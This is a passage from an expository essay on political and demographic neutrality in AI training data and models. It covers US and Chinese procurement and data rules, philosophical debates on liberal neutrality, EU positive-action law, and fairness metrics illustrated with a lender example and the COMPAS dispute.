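| Executive order, July 2025 | Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Accept contract terms that enforce the principles | Not mentioned separately, but choices about data could count if they intentionally slant the outputs |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Repeats the order's principles | Provide documents about the model and a way to report bad answers | Agencies can ask about training, but the guidance sets no required mix of data |
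| GSA clause, October 2026 | Asks for accuracy and objectivity, and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" | Make reasonable efforts, allow government tests and report changes that materially increase bias within seven days | Covers how vendors train a model, but sets no required mix of data |
| Pentagon memo, October 2026 | Applies the order's principles, with compliance mandatory | Provide documents that let officials judge compliance | Asks for information about the model, not a particular mix of data |

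The order's description of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) includes the distortion of facts about race or sex, which hardly anyone would defend. But it also includes concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism, and the left and right disagree about whether those concepts describe American society accurately. A model that treated them as either settled or dogma would be taking a side. The order's words "such as" leave room to apply the rule to conservative ideas too, although the order names none.

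The rule for developers is narrower than the order's title suggests. Developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user has asked for such judgments or can easily see them. A model may therefore write a left-leaning essay if the user asks for one. Under the order, the budget office must also let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. This resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency, in which a developer describes a model's bias instead of removing it.

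Because the rule depends on intention, it is easier on defaults than on deliberate choices. Suppose one company trains a model on whatever it finds online, and the corpus has twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. That company hasn't intentionally encoded anything. A second company adjusts its corpus to include more of some viewpoint and has to explain why. Even if the two models give equally slanted answers, only the second company seems to be at risk under the rule. This is convenient for vendors but makes little sense for a buyer who cares about the answers.

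The GSA clause depends less on intention. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" its model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to admit uncertainty. This covers training but doesn't tell a builder which documents to include. The government may also test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend its use at any time. Officials therefore choose the issues and the midpoint, and a new administration could change both.

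### Arguments over the American rules

Supporters have good reasons to worry about slanted chatbots. An interviewee, Burtell, told Fox News that "AI is persuasive and it also leans left" and that the combination may influence people's beliefs about policy. The Post's results support the claim about political lean, at least for several major models. Fisher and colleagues cite experiments in which biased models influenced people's political decisions, even when the people knew about the bias. The order also mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A government that uses a model to summarise history or answer the public can reasonably insist on accuracy.

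Supporters can add that the order affects only what the government buys. Fisher and colleagues warn that government limits on how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment, but the government normally has more freedom to set requirements for its own purchases.

Large customers can still influence products that other people use. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its political neutrality while the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". The campaign did not necessarily prompt the company's work. Anthropic says it has trained models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, and it began reporting tests of political bias in February 2025, five months before the order. But a developer that wants government contracts now has a financial reason to prefer the government's idea of the centre.

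Industry objected to several parts of the GSA's drafts. Will reports that some commenters disliked the term "unbiased AI principles", and the final clause mostly removes it, along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". If the government ends a contract for cause, vendors now pay at most 25% of the affected order for removing the model. An executive at the chip maker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the clause's requirements now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data.

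These changes make the clause easier to follow but don't resolve the main difficulty for vendors. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance satisfactorily. The final version drops that condition, so a vendor could make every reasonable effort, fail an automated test of "bias" and lose the business for as long as officials like. The obvious remedy would be to publish the test questions and grading rules, as Anthropic did with its own test, and to let vendors dispute the results.

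The Pentagon memo relies more on paperwork. It gives officials templates for choosing which documents to request, asking vendors for them and writing the requirements into contracts. It also acknowledges that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does. Documents are reasonable evidence of what a developer intended, but weaker evidence of what the model will output. An agency could learn more by also testing the model with a few hundred questions about the agency's work.

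### China's rules on training data

The Chinese government regulates training data much more directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It also requires providers to take measures against discrimination, including by ethnicity, belief, sex and age, when they select training data. Under Article 7, providers must work to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

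Like the American order, the Chinese measures call for accuracy and objectivity. But they also require support for one set of values, so they don't aim for balance between political viewpoints. An essay calling for an end to Communist Party rule would probably count as illegal content, while an essay in favour of the party would not.

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets numerical limits for checking data. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Inspectors must then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. The document lists 31 kinds of risk, including political offences, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A national standard that took effect in November 2025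 builds on it.

In effect, the Chinese state has written part of the quality filter. The limit on unacceptable content applies to each source as a whole, so a news site with 94 acceptable articles out of 100 is excluded entirely. Providers that use foreign material must also combine it reasonably with Chinese material.

The document also limits refusals. Providers need a set of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and another set of at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A provider therefore can't meet the requirements by making its model refuse all political questions.

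These rules determine what a model may learn about the Communist Party more than what it learns about American politics. DeepSeek must follow them when it offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, yet in the Post's test its V4 Pro model gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in 70% of cases, close to GPT-5.5's 80%.

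## Is neutrality worth aiming for?

Chatbot developers, government buyers and the lender all treat neutrality as good, although they define it differently. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether it is, usually by debating liberal neutrality, the principle that a government should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* notes that supporters see this principle as an extension of religious tolerance. On this view, a government that doesn't favour Catholics over Protestants shouldn't favour ambitious people over contemplative ones either.

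### Respect, power and predictability

In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls looks for political principles that people with conflicting religions and moral views could share. He hopes to build them from ideas already in a society's public culture, so that each citizen could support them for their own reasons. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued from equality instead. He thought that officials who prefer one idea of the good life fail to treat people with a different idea as equals.

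Charles Larmore bases his argument on respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. People can think and act on reasons, so if we want to coerce someone, we should offer principles "as justifiable to that person as they are to us". Suppose a city orders shops to close on Sundays. An atheist has no reason to accept that God commands it, but might accept that shop workers need a day off together.

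Joseph Raz replied that respecting people doesn't require respecting their current opinions, since they can change their minds. Martha Nussbaum answered that people's deepest beliefs are so central to their search for meaning that a government that disparages those beliefs marks the people who hold them as lesser citizens. Each point seems right for different parts of a dataset. Leaving out a false claim about vaccines doesn't insult the people who believe it, but a filter that labels one religion's scriptures "low quality" comes close to what Nussbaum describes.

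Another reason for neutrality is that it limits power. Officials who may not act on their personal views of the good life have one fewer excuse to interfere with people. According to the encyclopedia, George Sher, a critic of neutrality, objects that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent abuses of power. A corpus builder who has promised to ignore politics could still exclude a hostile newspaper and give its spelling errors as the reason.

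Predictability is an argument for stable, published rules, whether or not they are neutral. A borrower who knows that a lender ignores marital status can get divorced without worrying about credit, but a fixed quota is just as predictable as equal treatment.

### Procedure, aim and effect

*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) applies Rawls's three kinds of neutrality to AI. A procedure is neutral if people can justify it without relying on contested values. A policy is neutral in aim if it is not meant to promote a particular way of life, and neutral in effect if it leaves every way of life as successful as before. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which beliefs do well.

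Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, finds neutrality of aim too permissive. A government could make the majority's religion official solely to get people to obey the law more readily, without thinking the religion true or valuable. Its aim would be neutral, but hardly anyone would call the policy neutral. Neutrality of effect is too strict, because even basic freedoms make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain.

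Patten proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires equal help or hindrance rather than equal success. His example is a philanthropist who can give two projects the same amount of money or try to make them equally successful. A corpus builder might face a similar choice with £100,000 to digitise the texts of two religious traditions. One tradition has printed books that cost £10 each to scan, and the other has manuscripts that cost £40 each. The builder has to say which kind of equality it is promising, because splitting the money equally pays for 5,000 books and 1,250 manuscripts, while digitising equal numbers pays for 2,000 of each.

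| Kind of neutrality | What a corpus builder could promise | Could it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The same published rules for every document | Yes, although people can dispute the values behind the rules |
| Aim | No attempt to promote a religion or party | Yes, but outsiders can't easily check |
| Treatment | The same scanning budget for each tradition | Yes, and the accounts would show it |
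| Effect | No tradition gains or loses followers because of the corpus | No, because that depends on what other people do with it |

Rawls's neutrality of effect concerns society, but a builder can still promise something narrower about the corpus, for example that a filter keeps the same share of each tradition's texts.

The objection that neutrality rests on values of its own is old. Thomas Nagel complained in 1973 that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point suited people who mainly want to pursue their own path. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) tried to dispel the impression that his theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism. According to *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty*, Larmore made a similar complaint about John Stuart Mill, whose neutral principles he said rest on the disputed value of individuality.

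Patten's simpler answer is that neutrality can follow from a value that isn't neutral. A football referee stays neutral between the teams because he cares about fair matches, and he needn't be neutral about cheating. For Patten, the value is a fair opportunity for people to live by their own ideas of the good, so a government owes no neutrality to ideas that would deny others that opportunity. A dataset builder who accepts this can be neutral between religions and still exclude calls to persecute one of them.

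### Do the reasons apply to companies?

Much of this case depends on the special powers of governments. *Justice and human good* traces the demand for neutrality to the idea that a legitimate state doesn't force people to comply with values they could reasonably reject. Patten imagines a local authority that spends tax money on an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for other interests. People who don't care for lacrosse have to pay anyway, which leaves them less to spend on what they do value. He thinks this concern about fairness doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. Hodgson (2020), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, explains that Rawls's principles of justice also cover only major institutions, such as the constitution and the economic system.

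A Catholic publisher can release a corpus of Catholic theology without wronging anyone, since nobody has to use it. A lender's applicants, however, don't choose its model, and if every lender in town buys scores from the same firm, they can't avoid the model by going elsewhere. A popular web corpus can be similarly hard to avoid when dozens of companies train on it, even though no one forced them to. And when a government uses a company's model to assess benefit claims, the government's duty to be neutral applies to the model's assessments.

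Whether people can refuse to deal with the system therefore matters most. Larmore's argument applies only partly to companies, because a company can show disrespect without coercing anyone. The argument from predictability applies fully, because people plan around a lender's rules much as they plan around laws.

### Neither helping nor hindering

Raz gave the best-known criticism of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Iwasa (2010) sets out and defends Raz's main arguments in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Under Raz's strict definition, someone is neutral between two sides only if they help or hinder both equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal.

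Raz first separates neutrality from fairness, using an example from Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to support them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. The father has been neutral, but the younger child has good reason to feel badly treated.

Raz also argued that whether acting or refusing to act is neutral depends on the baseline, which is the situation that counts as doing nothing. He saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Uruguay, for example, had no trade with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. If it could have supplied something useful that only one side lacked, most people would say that starting to supply it during the war would break Uruguay's neutrality. But if withholding available help counts as a hindrance, refusing would break it too.

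Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what each side could rationally expect. A country that never expected supplies from Uruguay isn't worse off without them. Iwasa objects that rational people can expect different things, depending on their assumptions. Sadurski's test works well enough for a lender that changes its published rules halfway through an application, but it works badly where past neglect has lowered expectations. People with a regional accent may expect speech recognition to fail for them because it always has, but that expectation doesn't make it neutral to add another recording of newsreaders to the dataset.

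Iwasa takes Raz to mean that nobody can even approximate neutrality, which seems to conflict with Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree. These claims are compatible if degrees make sense only after someone has chosen a baseline. Selling one side in a war 10 tonnes of grain departs less from a baseline of no trade than selling it 1,000 tonnes, but the larger sale could be more neutral if the baseline is equal supplies for both armies.

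Iwasa also offers a mathematical argument. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the government can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three, and a real country has millions of citizens. This argument is limited because equal distance is only one way to be neutral. An election can be neutral by giving voters equal votes, even though the result is closer to what some of them want. Dataset builders often don't need to choose a single number, since they can publish every annotator's answer.

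Raz's most practical objection is that strict neutrality could let valuable things die out, including "many cherished aspects of our culture" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, a corpus that mirrors the web has very little text in a small language, so models trained on it will probably be poor at that language, and its speakers will have another reason to use English.

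The encyclopedia describes a version of neutrality that is limited to ideals reason can't rank and that even some opponents can accept. A dataset builder following it could favour kindness over cruelty but stay neutral between a life devoted to family and one devoted to science. People would still disagree about which ideals reason can't rank.

### The status quo as a baseline

In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised "status quo neutrality", the habit of using what people now have, including their property, income and preferences, as the baseline. Bennett's *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* quotes his summary that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality", while any departure looks partisan. Sunstein rejects this because the existing distribution is partly a product of law. Courts and legislatures decided what counts as property, so a government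 that leaves the distribution alone is also making a choice and needs a reason for it.

Dataset builders often have this habit. If someone at the lender proposes removing postcodes, managers will ask for evidence that the change is worth the loss of accuracy, though nobody asked for any when an engineer included postcodes ten years ago. On Sunstein's view, both decisions need a defence.

In his review of the book, Bennett thought that Sunstein applied "status quo" too broadly, including to opinions he disagreed with, and never explained what counts as a good enough reason. He also found that Sunstein often respected the status quo himself. Sunstein wanted far more regulation of broadcasters than of newspapers, a distinction American law already made. He also defended private property, arguing that stable expectations encourage investment and protect people from the whims of the state. Bennett's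 strongest point is that these expectations couldn't survive if officials had to justify every rule afresh.

These criticisms weaken Sunstein's theory more than his basic point. People's reliance on a default is a reason to keep it, and a builder can weigh that reason against others. But nobody can defend thousands of small choices one by one, so a workable rule would require reasons only for defaults that make a large measured difference to some group.

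### Anticlassification and antisubordination

American lawyers disagree in a similar way about what equality requires. Weerts and colleagues quote definitions of the two main views by law professors Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. On the anticlassification view, the government may not classify people by a forbidden category such as race, openly or in disguise. On the antisubordination view, equality is impossible in a deeply stratified society, so the law should reform the institutions that keep historically oppressed groups in an inferior position.

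Suppose a lender sets a lower cut-off score for group B, which has long faced discrimination, than for group A. A supporter of anticlassification objects to this as much as to a higher cut-off for B. A supporter of antisubordination condemns the higher cut-off but may approve of the lower one.

Colour-blindness is the anticlassification view applied to race. Its most famous defender is Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote in 1896 that "Our Constitution is color-blind" when he dissented from a Supreme Court ruling that allowed segregated railway carriages. Chief Justice John Roberts defended it in 2023, when the court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. He argued that college places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. He also argued that racial categories are crude, since "Asian" covers people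 from both China and India, and that the universities couldn't say when their preferences would end. Under the ruling, applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, as long as the university judges them as individuals.

In *The End of Race Politics* (2024), the writer Coleman Hughes argues that people should treat others without regard to race, in public policy and in private life. He adds that this colour-blindness doesn't mean pretending not to notice race, and he thinks governments should help people according to their economic circumstances. If 100 of the 500 applicants from group A and 250 of the 500 from group B have low incomes, a scheme for low-income applicants would reach 350 people, 71% of them from B. A scheme for group B would reach 500 people, half of whom don't have low incomes, and miss the 100 low-income applicants in A.

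This argument is strong if B's disadvantage consists of low income. It is much weaker if employers or lenders treat members of B worse than members of A with the same income, because a scheme based on income would miss that.

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, makes the case against colour-blindness in research on algorithms. She draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who identified four ways in which people make racial inequality seem reasonable:

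- They appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract and ignore who has had opportunities.
- They treat outcomes such as segregated neighbourhoods as natural.
- They blame the culture of the group that is worse off.
- They accept that racism exists but say it no longer matters much.

Watson-Daniels urges researchers to notice when they dismiss the racial context of a dataset and to take the experience of minorities seriously without assuming that every minority colleague is an expert on racism.

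The criticism is most convincing when history contradicts the explanation. American housing policies deliberately separated Black and white residents, so a dataset builder who treats segregated postcodes as a natural fact is mistaken. But an argument that can serve to excuse inequality may still be right. Roberts's point about limited places would need an answer even if everyone who made it had bad motives. Hughes could also accept that models should know facts about racial groups, which some models suppress when told to avoid bias.

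### How much preference European law allows

European law allows, but mostly doesn't require, "positive action", which means measures to make up for a group's past disadvantages. Weerts and colleagues review how the EU's Court of Justice has treated employers that prefer women.

| Case | Policy | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for equally qualified women in jobs where women are underrepresented | Unlawful |
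| *Marschall* (1997) | The same priority, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilt the balance | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A university could choose a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

An employer can therefore use sex to break a tie, provided that someone looks at each candidate's circumstances. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a hiring program might comply by treating candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than 0.05, and then preferring the underrepresented group. A woman with 0.90 could get the job ahead of a man with 0.92, but a person would still have to check for reasons to choose him.

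Their suggestion can produce inconsistent ties when there are three candidates. If they score 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first and third don't tie. To avoid this, the employer would have to divide the scores into fixed bands, and then a difference of 0.01 across a boundary would matter more than a difference of 0.04 within a band.

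Few automatic corrections for fairness would pass the court's tests for positive action. Weerts and colleagues argue that many don't have to, because they prevent discrimination and aren't positive action. They say that people who call every correction a preference have assumed that the uncorrected system was neutral.

### Data, models and decisions

Weerts and colleagues find this assumption in three places. The first is the data. Suppose recruiters notice ambition more readily in men than in equally ambitious women. A model trained on their past decisions learns the same bias. Correcting it requires some attention to sex, but this removes an unearned advantage for men without favouring women.

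The second is the model. Heart disease can present differently in women, so a program that knows each patient's sex may diagnose women better without becoming worse for men. But better predictions don't justify every use of sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected insurance premiums that used sex as a stand-in for things like life expectancy and driving behaviour.

Weerts and colleagues also discuss the dating app Breeze. Its developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned users and users of non-Dutch origin as often as others, or whether this would be preferential treatment. In 2023 the institute, whose opinions aren't legally binding, said that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures to stop the algorithm from disadvantaging these users.

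An app can exaggerate its users' preferences. Suppose groups A and B supply equal numbers of profiles, and users like 20% of the A profiles they see and 15% of the B profiles. If the app always recommends the group with the better chance of a like, it will never recommend B, even though the gap is only five percentage points. B gets 43% of the recommendations if the app recommends each group in proportion to its likes, and 50% if it recommends both equally often.

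Moving from 0% to 43% undoes the exaggeration. Continuing to 50% looks more like positive action, because the app stops following its users' average preferences. This can still be reasonable, since users remain free to like whomever they want.

The third place is the decision. Austria's employment service used a model to predict job seekers' prospects. It reduced support for people with more than a 66% chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months, and for those with less than a 25% chance of finding six months' work within two years. The service called the system objective. Sweden also uses statistical predictions but gives extra support to people with the worst prospects. Each policy could be based on perfectly accurate predictions, so the predictions can't settle which is better.

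### A wrong record or an unjust world

The argument is strongest when the data are wrong and gets weaker the further the cause of a gap lies from the dataset. In the lender's file, 250 borrowers from A and 150 from B repaid. Suppose an investigation explains the difference of 100.

| Cause | Borrowers from B | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A branch recorded their payments late, so they appear as defaulters | 50 | Correct the record |
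| The lender charged them higher interest than it charged A, and they couldn't pay | 25 | Offer B the same terms and predict repayment on those terms |
| They earn less than borrowers from A | 25 | Raise their incomes, or accept some losses as a deliberate policy |

Roberts and his critics could agree on the first remedy, which makes the file more accurate and gives nobody a preference. The entries in the second row are already accurate, so changing them to "repaid" would falsify them. But using them to predict what B would do on fair terms would also be a mistake. With both remedies in place, the lender would expect 225 of the 500 to repay.

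The last 25 defaults aren't errors of any kind. If the lender approves 250 people from B to match A, it will lend to 25 who can't repay, and the debt may leave them worse off. Weerts and colleagues warn that a lender that imposes equal approval rates assumes faulty measurement explains the whole difference between groups, so it may overcorrect and stray into positive action.

Later in the paper, though, they call the line between avoiding discrimination and positive action "artificially constructed", because it depends on which baseline people choose for social reality. They also worry that the line discourages companies from working on fairness at all. Someone does have to choose a baseline, but the two kinds of correction still need different evidence. An auditor can use bank statements to check late payments, but not to determine how much a lender should sacrifice to make up for low wages.

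Weerts and colleagues propose replacing the duty not to discriminate with a duty to take active steps against discrimination. A builder would have to justify any target variable associated with a protected attribute, take account of differences in accuracy between groups, and justify how the system turns predictions into decisions. European employers already have a similar duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. The proposal puts Sunstein's demand into practice, since keeping a default would also require a reason. It would probably be expensive for small firms, but scaling the duty to the size of the company, as disability law does, would help.

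### When each side has the better case

Neutrality is most attractive when people disagree in good faith about how to live and can't avoid the system. This happens when a government commissions a corpus for teaching ethics in state schools, because the children have to attend and their parents belong to different religions. Nobody could show that one family's idea of a good life is an error in the data. Neutrality also makes sense when people have little trust in the builder, because they can enforce a ban on taking sides more easily than a promise to take the right side.

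The case for departing from a default is strongest when someone can identify a harm, show how the default causes it and check whether the correction works. Breeze, for example, could check a correction by counting how often it recommended each group before and after the change. The departure is also easier to defend if nobody loses anything they were entitled to, as when a diagnostic program improves for women without getting worse for men.

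The hardest cases are when nobody knows why a gap exists. A lender that wrongly trusts its records will refuse people who would have repaid, while one that wrongly distrusts them will give people debts they can't afford. The lender could find out more by offering small loans, on the same terms as group A gets, to 100 applicants from group B whom it would normally refuse, and seeing how many repay.

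## Aiming for equal error rates instead

A lender that doesn't know why group B repays less often can still check who suffers from its mistakes. Some researchers think a fair model should make mistakes equally often in every group, whether or not its data count as neutral. But a model has several error rates, and it usually can't equalise all of them across groups.

### Counting the lender's mistakes

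Suppose the lender tests a model on its 1,000 past borrowers without showing it who repaid. The model would approve 250 people from A, of whom 200 repaid, and 150 from B, of whom 120 repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid (true positives) | 200 | 120 |
| Approved and defaulted (false positives) | 50 | 30 |
| Refused but repaid (false negatives) | 50 | 30 |
| Refused and defaulted (true negatives) | 200 | 320 |
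| True positive rate | 200/250 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 50/250 = 20% | 30/350 = 8.6% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 200/250 = 80% | 120/150 = 80% |

The true positive rate is the share of good applicants (those who would repay) that the model approves. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. The false negative rate is the share of good applicants it refuses, which is 20% in both groups here.

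Hardt and colleagues proposed that the true and false positive rates should each be the same in every group, a requirement they called equalised odds. In symbols, P(R | S, Y) = P(R | Y), where R is the decision, S is the group and Y is what actually happens. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the true positive rate. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Unlike independence, both versions allow a perfect predictor.

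Predictive parity starts from the decision instead of the outcome. It requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in every group. Statisticians call the proportion of positive predictions that are correct the positive predictive value (PPV). Other names for these fairness criteria are common. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for example, uses "separation" for equalised odds and "sufficiency" for predictive parity and related criteria.

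The lender's model meets equal opportunity and predictive parity, but it fails equalised odds because a defaulter from A is more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter from B.

### Who pays for each mistake

Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on what each kind of mistake does to people.

| Use of the prediction | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | The lender loses money, and the borrower has a debt they can't repay | A good applicant goes without a loan, and the lender loses the interest |
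| Jailing a defendant as high-risk | Someone who wouldn't reoffend goes to jail | Someone may become the victim of a crime |
| Offering help to a high-risk prisoner | Someone who doesn't need the help gets it | Someone who needs it goes without |

The last two rows could come from the same program with the same scores. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, a higher false positive rate for Black prisoners seems unfair to them if it leads to jail, but not if it leads to useful services.

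The lender could satisfy equalised odds by raising B's false positive rate to 20%. Hardt and colleagues describe how to adjust a finished model's decisions, partly at random. Here the lender would approve about 45 of the 350 people from B whom the model refused, and refuse about 5 of the 150 it approved. On average, it would still approve 120 good applicants from B, but also 70 defaulters instead of 30. B's predictive value would fall from 80% to 120/190, or 63%.

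This adjustment doesn't help B's good applicants as a group. About four of them gain a loan at random and about four lose one, while 40 more people take on debts they won't repay. If a repaid loan earns the lender £100 and a default costs it £200, its £6,000 profit on B becomes a £2,000 loss.

Hardt and colleagues regard this pressure on the decision-maker as an advantage. If the lender could identify A's defaulters as well as it identifies B's, it would approve only 21 of them instead of 50, and both groups would have a false positive rate of about 8.6%. Equalised odds therefore gives the lender a reason to pay for better information about A. But a lender could also respond by offering fewer loans, and much of the harm would then fall on applicants.

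The lender could also compromise by approving 50 defaulters from B along with the same 120 good applicants, which would halve the gap in false positive rates and lower B's predictive value to 71%.

### Why the criteria conflict

The lender's difficulty follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p would repay.

1. The number of good applicants the lender approves is TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate.
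2. Good applicants make up a share PPV of all approvals. For each good applicant the lender approves, it therefore approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of approved defaulters. Dividing by the number of all defaulters, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The right side of the equation is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for A and 3/7 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6% for B. Only the base rate, p, differs between the groups in this calculation.

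Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and drew the main conclusion from it. If two groups have different base rates, a lender using an imperfect model can equalize any two of PPV, true positive rate and false positive rate across the groups, but not all three.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

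- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 70%, 70% have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in every group.

They prove that a set of scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. To see why, suppose that in both groups good applicants score x on average and defaulters score y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, and therefore y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x). This gives y = 1 − x for A and y = 3/7 × (1 − x) for B. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction.

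Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a loan officer wouldn't remove the conflict between the conditions.

These results limit what a lender can achieve, but they would show that every lender is unfair only if fairness required all the conditions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (Erman, Furendal and Möller, 2025) discusses Otto Sahlgren's proposal to treat the results as a question of feasibility, which led him to a cautiously optimistic view.

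### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Officials in many American states use it to help decide bail, sentences and parole. It doesn't use race as an input.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested for a new crime within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. A false positive is therefore someone COMPAS marked as higher-risk who was not arrested again in that period.

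| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. The program's developer, Northpointe, replied that higher-risk scores were correct at about the same rate for both groups. Other researchers checked each score separately and found that COMPAS was also roughly calibrated.

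Both sides described the figures correctly. The identity shows how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, leaving a gap of about 17 points instead of the actual 21.

The gap still matters to the people affected. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals that penalty multiplied by the difference in their error rates. If the label added 100 days in jail, then among defendants who wouldn't be arrested again, Black defendants would spend 21 more days there, on average, than white defendants.

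Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and preferred to count only scores above 7. Chouldechova found that a substantial gap remained at that cut-off.

Barenstein (2019) later found, in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, that ProPublica had left people out of its dataset if it couldn't follow them for two years, unless they had been arrested again. This rule wrongly kept 998 people who had reoffended. Removing them lowers the overall two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. If the false negative rate stays the same, the PPV for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%.

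The mistake doesn't affect the false positive rate, which depends only on people who weren't arrested again, and it has little effect on the false negative rate, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But by 2019 the data had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness, and other researchers had generally tested their methods on the data without checking how ProPublica had selected the cases.

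### Evidence of unfairness, or unfairness itself?

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the two sides were answering different questions. She considers predictive parity a poor measure of fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. A court that cared equally about both groups should weigh a wrongful detention against a missed crime the same way for each, and the different ratios raise the suspicion that this didn't happen.

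Hellman doesn't think unequal ratios are unfair in themselves, because base rates also affect them. The lender's ratio is 1 for group A and 0.43 for group B, even though its approvals are equally reliable in both. She treats a difference as a reason to check whether the data is biased or the model makes an earlier injustice worse.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) are more sceptical of error rates. They note that groups can differ in how risk is distributed among their members, not only in average risk. A group with many borderline cases will produce more mistakes than one whose members are nearly all safe or nearly all risky. Equalising the error rates may then require treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. They generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off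 to everyone.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a clear example of this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). People receive coins at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A program uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. Suppose the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

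| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Heads (base rate) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
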